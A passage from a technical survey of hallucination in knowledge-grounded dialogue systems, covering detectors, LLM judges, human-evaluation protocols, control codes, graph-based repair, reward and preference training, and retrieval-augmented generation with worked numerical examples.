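| FaithDial | CMU-DoG | 21.8% | 48.4% |

The critic's estimate was almost exactly right in the first row, much too low in the second and fifth, and much too high in the other two. It can't give a reliable rate, but it can identify a large improvement, since its correlation with the human rates across the same seven T5 systems is 0.97. A developer who saw only the 1.4% would think the problem was nearly solved, although people found hallucinations in one reply in five.

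### Recent detectors

HALT-RAG, Goswami and Kurra's detector, combines the outputs of two pre-trained entailment models with simple features such as length and word overlap. A small classifier uses these to estimate the probability that the text is hallucinated. They tested it on HaluEval, a benchmark with separate tasks for question answering, summaries and dialogue. HALT-RAG's F1 was 0.979 on question answering but only 0.739 on dialogue, where its precision was 0.706, its recall 0.776 and its accuracy 72.6%.

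These figures imply that half of the dialogue examples were hallucinated, so flagging every reply would have given an F1 of 0.667, not far below HALT-RAG's score. They also imply that HALT-RAG wrongly flagged about 32% of the good replies. If only 10% of a system's replies were hallucinated and HALT-RAG's error rates stayed the same, just 21% of the replies it flagged would be hallucinated.

HALT-RAG can also leave uncertain cases undecided. When it skipped about 10% of the dialogue examples, precision rose to 0.783, while F1 fell slightly to 0.724. This option would suit a system that can pass the undecided replies to a person.

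*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to give a verdict and explain it. Its definition of support uses the same "according to" test as AIS. A larger model wrote explanations for the training examples, and the researchers kept those that helped predict the correct label. They then rewarded the model for correct verdicts and for explanations that led an untrained model to the correct verdict.

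They tested it on 12 datasets, mostly summaries, answers to questions and claims for fact-checking. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and hallucinated text. The costs are for checking 1,200 examples.

| Model | Mean macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck, a specialised detector | 80.7 | – |
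| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 56.3 | – |

The low cost is a more convincing advantage than the 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2. In the original benchmarks, 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and human annotators had mislabeled 6.6%, so Si and colleagues used a cleaned version. A detector that does well on summaries may do worse on short replies that depend on earlier turns.

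### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can judge whether a reply is supported, without further training, if its prompt includes the snippet, the conversation, the reply and a definition of hallucination. The result depends on the prompt. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (August 2026), which uses its own definition of hallucination, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge replies on FaithDial from Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model. After the researchers edited Dream's weights, the share of replies judged as hallucinated fell from 93% to 50%.

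FaithCritic measured a much smaller drop, from 92% to 74%, or from 85.9% to 75.4% in the paper's table for the full test set. The paper reports no human check, so it is unclear whether Claude's or FaithCritic's estimate is closer to the truth. Claude was prompted to count broken text as hallucination, so part of its 43-point fall could be because the edited model produced fewer broken replies.

The judge also saw the human reference reply, labelled "Gold Response". This may have led it to mark a supported reply as wrong because the reply used different information from the snippet than the reference did. Leaving the reference out is safer when the only question is whether the snippet supports the model's reply.

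A judge model can also give higher scores to longer answers, to the first of two answers, or to its own text. Judging one reply at a time removes the effect of order, and using a different company's model as the judge reduces the risk of self-preference. In Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's tests with Balzac's novels, GPT-5 mini graded all four models, including itself. A strict answer key limited the room for bias in those tests, but open conversation usually has no such key.

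### Perfect scores for useless systems

A system can score well on measures of support without being useful to talk to. If it answers every question with "I don't know", it makes no unsupported claims, so its hallucination rate is zero. A system that copies the snippet every time also has a hallucination rate of zero, along with perfect lexical precision. Its Knowledge F1 is perfect too if the snippet is the gold knowledge. This problem is most serious when developers tune a system to these measures.

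A developer can detect unnecessary refusals by including test questions that the snippet answers and counting how many the system answers correctly. Suppose one system answers all 100 such questions, and the snippet supports 80 of its answers. Another system answers only 20, all with support from the snippet. The second has a lower hallucination rate, 0% compared with 20%, but it gives the user only 20 supported answers instead of 80.

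Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's results include a milder case. Telling GPT-5 mini not to make anything up raised its score for avoiding invented answers from 74.1% to 89.8%, averaged over all text lengths, but lowered the share of stated facts that it found from 96.4% to 90.3%. A developer who looked only at the first score would have missed this drop. The test should also include questions that the snippet can't answer, because refusing is the right response to those.

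To detect copying, the developer can ask people to rate how well each reply suits the conversation. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues did this for T5 models trained on FaithDial. Adding control codes lowered the hallucination rate only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.8%. But the average score for cooperativeness fell from 3.63 to 2.55 out of 4, and the score for putting the snippet into new words fell from 2.43 to 1.42.

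An automatic check can also measure copying by averaging the length of the stretches that a reply copies from the snippet. The average is 11 words for the bare copy about *Mean Girls* and one word for the paraphrase. This average does not measure usefulness, since a direct quotation is sometimes the best answer.

### A protocol for human evaluation

Because the automatic measures have these faults, a claim that a system hallucinates less needs support from at least one human evaluation. The protocol below combines the better parts of the studies above. Each annotator in one group answers the first three questions in order, and a separate group answers the last.

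| Question | Evidence to show | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Can you tell what the reply means? | Conversation | Yes, no |
| Does the snippet support every claim in the reply, whether or not the claim is true? | Conversation and snippet | All, some, none, no factual claims, unclear |
| Does the reply suit the user's last message? | Conversation | 1 to 4 |
| Is any claim in the reply false? | Conversation and outside sources | Yes, no, cannot determine |

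Annotators should see the snippet exactly as the model received it. They also need the conversation to understand the reply, but they shouldn't count an earlier claim by the user as support. They should not see the human reference reply or the name of the system. Shuster and colleagues showed their annotators the reference reply, which may encourage people to reward similarity to it, but sensibly allowed them to answer "unclear".

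Different groups of annotators judge support and truth, because people who know that a claim is true may mark it as supported even when the snippet doesn't support it. Checking truth takes longer, so the annotators who do it could check every reply with unsupported claims but only a random sample of the others. The sample is necessary because a reply can be supported by a wrong snippet and therefore be false. The instructions also need a rule for opinions and personal remarks, and the simplest is to record them separately.

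Rearranging the margin-of-error formula used for the data audit gives the number of replies needed for a margin E at 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the expected rate. The safest assumption is p = 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A margin of 5 points then requires 385 replies, and a margin of 3 points requires 1,068. Each reply should come from a different conversation, because errors in the same conversation may be related.

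Estimating the difference between two systems to within 5 points takes 769 replies from each if the samples are independent. It takes fewer if both systems reply to the same turns, about 308 if their labels differ on only 20% of those turns. If annotators find no false statements in 200 replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

At least three people should label each reply, after a practice round of about 100 examples with feedback, as in BEGIN. The report should give both the raw agreement and a statistic that corrects for chance. For two annotators, this is Cohen's kappa, which Fleiss' kappa extends to more:

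κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who each mark 80% of replies as supported would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with missing labels and ordered scales, so it suits the 1 to 4 question. Rashkin and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.88 for faithfulness, compared with 0.7 for the three labels in BEGIN. If agreement is low, the instructions probably need work before anyone labels the full sample.

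A developer can then run an automatic detector on a larger set and use the human labels to correct its estimate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of unsupported replies that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of supported replies that it flags by mistake. HALT-RAG's rates on dialogue are about 78% and 32%, so if it flags 40% of a system's replies, only about 17% of all the replies are actually unsupported. Both rates should come from human labels on the same system's replies, because a detector can be too strict with one system and too lenient with another, as FaithCritic was.

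## Making replies keep to the supplied knowledge

Developers can also use measures of support to steer a model. Rashkin and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and T5 on Wizard of Wikipedia, where the human replies vary widely in style. In the training set, 44% of replies use the first person, and on average only 43% of a reply's words appear in the snippet. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce this mixture, so they labelled the different kinds of reply to be able to request one kind.

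### Control codes in the input

A control code is a special token placed at the start of the input to specify the style of the reply. During training, the program sets three codes by examining the human reply. When the system is in use, there is no human reply, so the program always sets the codes to the values in the last column.

| Code | How the program sets it in training | Value in use |
|---|---|---|
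| Objective voice | Does the reply contain a first-person singular pronoun? | No |
| Lexical precision | Is the share of the reply's words that appear in the snippet in the top, middle or bottom third of the training data? | Top third |
| Entailment | Does a RoBERTa classifier predict that the snippet entails the reply? | Yes |

The loss is still the cross-entropy of the human reply, but the model now predicts each token from the codes as well as the history and the snippet.

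Suppose one crowdworker answers the question about Gouda with "A Dutch city" and another with "I love it on toast". Without codes, GPT-2 learns to give some probability to both kinds of answer after the same input. Adding codes makes the inputs different, so the model can learn to use the snippet after one set of codes and to chat after the other.

Each code improved all three measures, including the two it wasn't based on. On the development set's seen topics, the classifier rated 34.9% of GPT-2's replies as entailed without any codes and 50.1% with the objective-voice code alone. This increase fits the finding that much of the unsupported content is personal disclosure. The share rose to 69.7% with the entailment code alone and to 72.3% with all three codes.

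### Resampling the output

Resampling requires no retraining. The program samples a reply, checks it against the same three measures and, if it fails any of them, discards it and samples again. Rashkin and colleagues allowed up to ten tries. These are the results on the test set's seen topics, in percent:

| Model | Steering | No first person | Lexical precision | Predicted entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
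| GPT-2 | Neither | 50.9 | 56.1 | 34.2 |
| | Codes | 99.3 | 76.6 | 73.8 |
| | Resampling | 75.1 | 70.4 | 71.4 |
| | Both | 99.9 | 83.1 | 93.9 |
| T5 | Neither | 51.1 | 64.0 | 45.1 |
| | Codes | 99.7 | 84.3 | 89.0 |
| | Resampling | 77.5 | 73.3 | 74.7 |
| | Both | 99.8 | 85.0 | 94.0 |

Results on unseen topics were almost the same. T5 gained more from the codes than GPT-2 did, but with both methods the two models had nearly equal predicted entailment.

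If each GPT-2 sample had an independent 34.2% chance of being entailed, ten samples would include an entailed reply 98.5% of the time. Resampling reached only 71.4%, partly because a reply also had to pass the other two checks. GPT-2 probably also repeats the same kind of failing reply on some turns. The codes make a passing reply more likely on each try, which explains why combining them with resampling works so well.

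Filtering the training data, a cruder method, worked about as well as the codes. Rashkin and colleagues trained T5 on only the 12,000 or so replies, out of 73,571, that met all three conditions. Its predicted entailment was 91.9%, compared with 89.0% for codes and 94.0% for codes with resampling. The main advantage of codes is that a developer can change them to get a chattier style from the same model.

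### The problem with grading a model on its own targets

The entailment scores above are circular because the same kind of classifier sets the entailment code, selects which samples to keep and scores the result. If it wrongly accepts some unsupported replies, resampling will keep them and the score will still rise. Rashkin and colleagues expected this to favor their models, so they relied more on human ratings, given here for T5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

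| T5 version | Predicted entailment | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.1% | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| Codes | 89.0% | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Resampling | 74.7% | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
| Both | 94.0% | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

The codes raised human-rated faithfulness by almost a point, so most of their benefit is real. Adding resampling to the codes raised predicted entailment by five points, but human-rated faithfulness fell from 4.64 to 4.42, a statistically significant drop. A developer who looked only at the classifier would have chosen the less faithful system. The GPT-2 versions have no human ratings.

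None of the three measures checks whether a reply suits the conversation. In one example, the user asked when a chemist developed Chanel's No. 5 perfume. Plain T5 answered that "he was making it in the 1920s", while T5 with codes copied a 27-word sentence about flappers and the spirit of the decade.

Codes can also fail to prevent the claims they are meant to stop. When GPT-2 with codes was asked whether it had ever been snowboarding, it replied, "yes, it's popular in the united states." The reply doesn't use the word "I", but the "yes" still means that GPT-2 has been snowboarding. The rest of the reply is misleading too, because the snippet was about snowboarding's declining popularity.

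### An independent audit of the codes

Dziri, Milton and colleagues included GPT-2 with control codes in their audit. Linguists labelled the replies, so these results don't depend on the classifier. The figures are percentages, and the remaining replies were generic.

| Dataset | Writer | Unsupported | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Human | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
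| | GPT-2 | 81.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| | GPT-2 with codes | 36.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 |
| CMU-DoG | Human | 66.5 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| | GPT-2 | 81.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| | GPT-2 with codes | 67.0 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| Topical-Chat | Human | 63.9 | 22.9 | 0.5 |
| | GPT-2 | 79.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| | GPT-2 with codes | 65.2 | 12.1 | 20.7 |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, the codes raised the share of supported replies from 15.3% to 61.5%. This gain of 46.2 points is larger than the 39.6 points measured with the classifier, so circularity does not explain it. However, uncooperative replies account for 38.4 of those 46.2 points. Most of these replies copied large parts or all of the snippet without adapting it to the conversation. The share of replies that were both supported and cooperative rose by only 7.8 points, with a margin of error of 7.1.

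Dziri, Milton and colleagues were not surprised by the copying, because the codes steer GPT-2 towards as much overlap with the snippet as possible. Leaving out the lexical precision code might not reduce copying much. With the entailment code alone, 72.6% of the words in GPT-2's replies came from the snippet, compared with 76.6% with all three codes.

On CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, the codes reduced unsupported content only to about the human level. Few of the human replies in those datasets follow their snippets, so the model had fewer good examples to learn from.

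The audit suggests that control codes harm replies much more than Rashkin and colleagues' relevance ratings indicate, since those fell by only 0.18 points. Those ratings were for T5 and measured whether the reply was a natural response to the previous message. But the FaithDial evaluation also found that control codes made T5 much less cooperative, so the problem isn't limited to GPT-2.

### Neural Path Hunter: repairing a finished reply

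If only a name is wrong, a program can keep the rest of the reply and replace the name. Dziri and colleagues built Neural Path Hunter to do this for conversations based on a knowledge graph. It works on the output of any dialogue model, in four steps:

1. A critic, based on RoBERTa, reads the history, the supplied facts and the reply, and marks each word as invented or not.
2. The program masks the marked names. A smaller RoBERTa computes a vector, h, for each gap from the surrounding text.
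3. A GPT-2 model combines h with the vector e of the name chosen for the previous gap to produce a query, q.
4. The program scores the names in the part of the graph around the current subject and inserts the best one.

The query and the score are

qᵢ = GPT-2( W [eᵢ₋₁ ; hᵢ] )

score(o) = Σₖ cₖ × qₖ × oₖ

where W is a learned matrix, c is the vector of the current subject, o is the vector of a candidate name and k runs over their components. The query acts as a relation such as "wrote", so a candidate scores well if the graph suggests that it stands in that relation to the subject.

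Dziri and colleagues had no labelled errors for training the critic, so they corrupted human replies from OpenDialKG. They replaced names with others of the same type from outside the relevant part of the graph in 60% of the corrupted examples, and swapped subjects and objects in the other 40%. They then tested the critic on 500 real GPT-2 replies in which people had marked the invented text. Its precision was 83% and its recall was 61%. Recall was 47% for a critic trained only on replaced names and 33% for one trained only on swaps.

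The lookup needs its own training signal. Dziri and colleagues added a contrastive loss that trains it to score the correct name above 50 wrong names drawn from nearby in the graph. The correct name ranked first 73% of the time with this loss, compared with 2% without it.

In the conversation about Roald Dahl, GPT-2 generated the claim that he "also wrote The Time Machine and The Invisible Man". The critic marked both titles, the program masked them, and the lookup replaced them with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, which the graph connects to Dahl. The repaired reply is true, but *The BFG* was not in the two facts given to GPT-2, so the method also adds to the supplied knowledge.

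Dziri and colleagues tested the method on three systems. They included AdapterBot, which adds small trained modules to a fixed dialogue model, and GPT2-KE, a GPT-2 trained on extra conversations made from the knowledge. Human judges assessed 200 replies per system, all of which the critic had flagged.

| System | FeQA, before and after | Replies flagged by the critic | Flagged replies that people judged hallucinated |
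|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.5 → 29.0 | 19.0% → 11.7% | 97.5% → 56.5% |
| AdapterBot | 23.1 → 27.2 | 26.7% → 18.5% | 95.5% → 59.0% |
| GPT2-KE | 19.5 → 26.2 | 28.9% → 20.3% | 97.0% → 58.5% |

The paper's headline figure is an average relative improvement of 20.35% across the three systems in FeQA, the question-answering measure. GPT-2's improvement was 9.2%.

The human result covers only the replies that the critic flagged. These were 19% of GPT-2's replies, so a fall of 41 points among them lowers the rate over all replies by only about 8 points. The annotators also saw the newly retrieved facts when they judged the repaired replies, which made those replies more likely to count as supported. The share of fluent replies fell from 92.5% to 88.5%.

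Dziri and colleagues describe three ways the repair can fail:

- The right name isn't nearby in the graph. GPT-2 recommended *The Sea of Monsters* "by John Green" to a fan of *Thirteen Reasons Why*. The method replaced Green with Jay Asher, who wrote *Thirteen Reasons Why* but not the book it was recommending.
- The critic misses an error. In a reply that gave a film both a wrong writer and a wrong star, it corrected only the star.
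- The new name is of the wrong type. One repaired reply about the footballer Wayne Rooney says that "he is married to United Kingdom".

Masking every name, instead of only those the critic marked, lowered GPT-2's FeQA score to 18.2, well below its score without any repair. The lookup therefore helps only when the critic is reasonably accurate. It also can't remove an invented opinion or childhood, because it replaces only names.

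### RHO: giving the model the structure of the graph

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RHO (ρ)*, tried to prevent wrong names from appearing in the first place. Besides the triples written as plain text, RHO gives the model vectors learned from the graph itself. Its base model is BART, and it adds three vectors together for each word of the conversation that names something in the graph:

input vector = word embedding + local vector + global vector

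The local vector represents the entity or relation that the word refers to. It comes from TransE, which learns vectors such that the subject's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the object's vector. If the user mentions *X-Men 2*, each token of the title receives the film's vector. The global vector is a weighted average over all the supplied triples, with more weight on those that match the word, so the title's tokens also receive information about who directed the film.

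RHO then generates several candidate replies and re-ranks them. For each candidate, a small recurrent network estimates the probability of retracing the supplied facts through the graph. RHO chooses the reply with the highest probability, on the assumption that the facts are easier to retrace from a faithful reply.

Three annotators judged 100 replies from each system.

| System | Faithful | Extrinsic only | Intrinsic only |
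|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter | 72.7% | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| BART with Neural Path Hunter | 75.0% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| RHO without re-ranking | 80.7% | 10.7% | 7.7% |
| RHO | 81.7% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the added vectors, and most of it was in extrinsic hallucinations. The one-point gain from re-ranking is too small to distinguish from chance. Ji and colleagues report that RHO's advantage over the other systems is statistically significant, but the percentages appear to count all 300 judgments, three for each reply. Judgments of the same reply are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than 300 separate replies would provide.

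Re-ranking raised the score on FeQA, an automatic measure, from 46.0 to 48.0, compared with 40.8 for GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter. Ji and colleagues' GPT-2 scored 39.6 without any repair, whereas Dziri and colleagues had measured 26.5 for theirs, so FeQA scores from different papers are not comparable.

RHO's replies were also judged more fluent than those of GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter, but some were stiff. In one conversation, the assistant asked whether the user would also like more modern autobiographies. RHO wrote the user's next turn and began it with "The Rise of Theodore Roosevelt has genre Autobiography", which is little more than the triple.

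### Changing the training objective

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment*, added a reward for support, which cross-entropy lacks. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 as usual, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes a reply Y from the snippet K, and a BERT classifier scores the pair:

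reward = R(K, Y) − penalty for moving away from the original model

The penalty depends on the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions differ from those before this training. The penalty discourages the model from producing unnatural text that the classifier scores highly. The paper shows the two terms as a sum, but the penalty has to reduce the reward to have this effect.

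Xue and colleagues combined this with a method called K-DIAL. It adds units to the feed-forward networks in GPT-2's top three layers, where earlier research had located stored facts. Only the new units learn at first, and only from the names in the replies. The program then freezes them and fine-tunes the rest of the model. These are the results on Wizard of Wikipedia:

| GPT-2 size | Training | Consistent, by classifier | Q² | Knowledge F1 |
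|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Ordinary | 5.7 | 55.6 | 46.5 |
| | Reward | 8.4 | 59.1 | 47.2 |
| | Reward and K-DIAL | 11.6 | 63.3 | 50.3 |
| Large | Ordinary | 40.2 | 76.1 | 68.5 |
| | Reward | 44.4 | 80.3 | 70.4 |
| | Reward and K-DIAL | 46.4 | 82.7 | 72.4 |
| XL | Ordinary | 48.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
| | Reward | 49.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| | Reward and K-DIAL | 50.1 | 83.9 | 76.4 |

Moving from the medium model to the large one helped far more than any change in training. The methods helped the XL model less than the other two. The consistency score is partly circular because its classifier and the reward model were trained on the same three datasets. Q² is more independent, and it improved at every model size.

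These scores are useful only for comparisons within the paper. The large model's word overlap with the human replies was 76.2, while GenKS reached only 38.8 on the same dataset when given the gold sentence.

People rated 100 replies from each version of the large model. The share they considered consistent with the knowledge rose from 0.65 to 0.69 with the reward and to 0.74 with both methods. On CMU-DoG, it rose from 0.69 to 0.74 with the reward and to 0.76 with both methods. With so few replies, the gains on either dataset alone could be due to chance, but gains on both are encouraging.

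The reward can also favour evasive answers. In one example, the snippet says that genres such as Italo disco and dance-pop grew in the 1980s as disco went out of fashion, and the user asks what music was coming out then. Ordinary GPT-2 answered disco, which contradicts the snippet. The model trained with the reward said that disco had been most popular before the 1980s, which avoids the contradiction but doesn't answer the question. The K-DIAL version listed the right genres.

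A contrastive loss instead teaches the model which words to avoid. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, used one with BART. They took true sentences and replaced part of each with a plausible error, drawn from similar articles or from the model's own output. For example, "Montreal, Quebec, Canada" replaced "Paris" as the birthplace of the footballer Thierry Henry. The loss is

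L = −Σ [ φⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − φⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ) ]

where pⱼ is the model's probability for token j, and φⱼ is 1 for an original token and 0 for a replaced one. If the model gives "Montreal" a probability of 0.30, the penalty is 0.357. At 0.01, it is only 0.010. Ordinary cross-entropy would lower the probability of "Montreal" only as a side effect of raising that of "Paris".

Sun, Shi and colleagues' system receives no snippet when it replies, so the raters checked whether its replies were true rather than whether a snippet supported them. Factuality rose from 0.76 to 0.89 on seen topics and from 0.82 to 0.87 on unseen ones. With 100 examples per set, only the gain on seen topics is larger than sampling error. When they used random text instead of confusing errors, Knowledge F1 on seen topics fell from 22.3 to 20.8.

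A system with a snippet could use the same loss by replacing supported names in the reply with unsupported ones. The FaithDial project's extra loss against hallucinated replies is based on a similar idea.

### The same ideas in larger models

Larger models still need some way to keep to a source. Ji and colleagues gave ChatGPT 50 examples from OpenDialKG. In one example, the only supplied fact was that Luke Bryan composed "We Rode in Trucks". ChatGPT also mentioned "Country Girl (Shake It for Me)", a real Luke Bryan song that was not in the input. Many of its other replies added material in the same way.

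*Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) also uses control codes, one for faithful output and one for unfaithful output. The method creates unfaithful examples by disabling the attention heads that help the model use its context. These errors should resemble the model's own mistakes more closely than randomly swapped names do. During generation, the method compares the predictions under the two codes and amplifies the difference, much as context-aware decoding amplifies the difference between predictions made with and without the supplied text.

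Other researchers use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of good and bad replies to the same input. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) ] )

Here y⁺ is the faithful reply, y⁻ is the unfaithful one, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this training, β sets the strength and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as π favours the faithful reply more than π₀ did. This method is closely related to the reward method used on GPT-2 but needs no separate reward model.

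*Context-DPO* (2024) applies this loss to questions where the context and the model's stored knowledge give different answers. Training raised the average score of the context's answer by 16.8 to 21.0 points at the tokens that distinguish the two answers. A model trained this way will also be more likely to follow a wrong context.

Good pairs are expensive to write by hand. *RAC* (2026) makes them automatically for search systems that ask users clarifying questions. To produce an unfaithful question, it mixes the predictions of a model that uses the retrieved passages with those of one that doesn't. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the mixture. Low values give fluent questions that stay close to the passages, and the amount of invented content increases as the value rises.

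Rewarding only correct answers can make a model less faithful. *GRACE* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward for its final answers. Answer quality rose, but the faithfulness of its reasoning steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judge model and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Adding a reward for each faithful step reversed the decline and also improved the answers slightly. Neither judge was the model that supplied the reward, so this evaluation is less circular than the one used for the control codes.

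The uncooperative replies in the audit are a reason to reward usefulness as well as support. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model this way on long documents. One judge checks that the context supports every claim, and the reward also depends on how well the reply follows the user's instructions. Copying a passage would satisfy the first requirement but often fail the second. Some training questions require the model to combine facts from several documents, so copying a single passage is even less useful.

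### Choosing a remedy

The choice of method depends on which errors a system makes and whether the developer can retrain it. A developer who can only use a model through another company's API can still resample or repair its replies, but usually can't add graph vectors or change the training loss.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it mends | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes | Retraining on replies scored for support | Personal remarks and other unsupported content | Much more copying, with 42.0% of GPT-2's replies uncooperative on Wizard of Wikipedia |
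| Resampling | Automatic checks on each reply | Replies that fail the checks | Up to ten times as much generation, and it can select replies that fool the classifier |
| Training only on supported replies | A classifier to filter the data | Much the same content as control codes | Five-sixths of the training replies in Rashkin and colleagues' test |
| Neural Path Hunter | A knowledge graph and a trained critic | Wrong names | Some fluency, and it misses many errors |
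| RHO | A knowledge graph and retraining | Mainly names and details from outside the source | Some stiff replies |
| Reward for support | A reward model trained on labelled replies | Contradictions and unsupported claims | A second round of training, and sometimes evasive answers |
| Contrastive or preference training | Pairs of good and bad text | Plausible errors like those in the pairs | Little benefit if the bad examples are unlike the model's real errors |

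## How retrieval-grounded systems find and combine documents

The methods described so far assume that the model's input already contains some knowledge. A retrieval-grounded system instead searches a large collection, such as all of Wikipedia, for knowledge to use in each reply. Its designers must decide how the system turns a conversation into a search and how it combines several documents into one reply.

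### Searching with vectors

Older search programs match words. BM25, a common method, ranks a passage highly if it contains many of the query's words, and gives more weight to rare ones. It works well for unusual names but can miss a passage with different wording. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about who the "bad guy" is in *The Lord of the Rings*. A passage about an actor who played "the villain Sauron" answers it without using the words "bad guy".

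Their system, DPR, compares vectors instead of words:

1. A program splits English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each.
2. A BERT network converts each passage, along with the title of its article, into a vector of 768 numbers. The program does this once and stores the vectors in an index.
3. When a query arrives, a second BERT network converts it into a vector of the same length.
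4. The program returns the k passages whose vectors have the highest dot product with the query's vector.

With q for the query and z for a passage, the score is

score(q, z) = E_Q(q) · E_P(z)

where E_Q and E_P are the two networks. A single network that processed the query and passage together could compare them in more detail, but it would have to run 21 million times for every query. DPR encodes only the query at search time, and a library called FAISS finds the closest stored vectors without checking them all.

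To train the two networks, Karpukhin and colleagues used questions paired with passages that answer them. The loss for each question is

L = −log( exp(score of the right passage) / Σ exp(score of each candidate passage) )

This has the same form as TransferTransfo's loss for picking the human reply. Each question in a batch of 128 uses the passages for the other 127 as wrong candidates, which saves computation. Training also included one passage per question that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer, so shared words alone were not enough to find the right one. DPR found answers more often than BM25 on four of five test sets. The exception was SQuAD, whose annotators wrote the questions while looking at the passages, so the two shared many words.

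### Why a conversation is a harder query

Shuster and colleagues quote a Wizard of Wikipedia conversation about Elvis Presley in which the wizard mentions a planned trip to Graceland and family in Tennessee. The user replies that they would love to tour the house too, then asks, "Which one of his songs is your favorite?" A query that encodes only this message leaves out Presley's name, but encoding the whole conversation also brings in the trip and Tennessee, so the search may return passages about those. Shuster and colleagues found that searching with the full conversation worked better than using only the latest turn.

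Many dialogue turns aren't questions. Dozens of passages could supply something interesting to say in reply to "I love Gouda", but DPR learned from factual questions, where a passage either contains the answer or doesn't.

Shuster and colleagues tried several ways to improve the search. One adds a Poly-encoder, which represents the conversation with several vectors and weights them differently for each passage. Searching all of Wikipedia this way is too slow, so the simplest version only re-ranks the passages that DPR has already found.

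Another, ReGReT, searches twice. The model writes a draft reply after the first search, and the program uses the draft as the query for the second. A draft that names "Heartbreak Hotel" could lead to a passage about that song. A bad draft could also lead to the wrong passage. When BART answered the Presley question without retrieval, it named "Love Me Do", which is by the Beatles.

### RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token

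Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined DPR with BART and called the result RAG. In training, DPR retrieves five or ten passages. BART processes each one separately, joined to the user's input, so it makes a separate prediction for each passage. RAG then averages these predictions. The weights come from a softmax over the retrieval scores:

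p(z | x) = exp(score(x, z)) / Σ exp(score of each retrieved passage)

Here x is the input. RAG-Sequence averages over whole replies, and RAG-Token averages at every token:

RAG-Sequence: p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

RAG-Token: p(y | x) ≈ Πᵢ Σ_z p(z | x) p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The order of the sum and the product matters in practice. Suppose a user asks for a Dutch cheese and the province it comes from. The search returns two documents, one stating that Gouda is named after a city in South Holland and the other that Edam is named after a town in North Holland. The softmax converts their scores of 12.0 and 12.4 to weights of about 0.4 and 0.6.

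The reply has two tokens, a cheese followed by a province. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity the province's probabilities don't depend on the cheese.

| | With the Gouda document | With the Edam document |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the document | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| First token: Gouda | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| First token: Edam | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Second token: South Holland | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second token: North Holland | 0.1 | 0.9 |

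"Gouda" has a probability of 0.3 even with the Edam document because the model's stored knowledge makes such a famous cheese likely.

RAG-Token averages the first token and then the second:

P(Gouda) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54

P(North Holland) = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58

Its most probable reply is therefore "Gouda, North Holland", which joins half of one document's fact to half of the other's. RAG-Sequence multiplies the two tokens' probabilities within each document before averaging, so the same reply has a probability of only

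0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.198

| Reply | True? | RAG-Token | RAG-Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gouda, South Holland | Yes | 0.227 | 0.342 |
| Edam, North Holland | Yes | 0.267 | 0.382 |
| Gouda, North Holland | No | 0.313 | 0.198 |
| Edam, South Holland | No | 0.193 | 0.078 |

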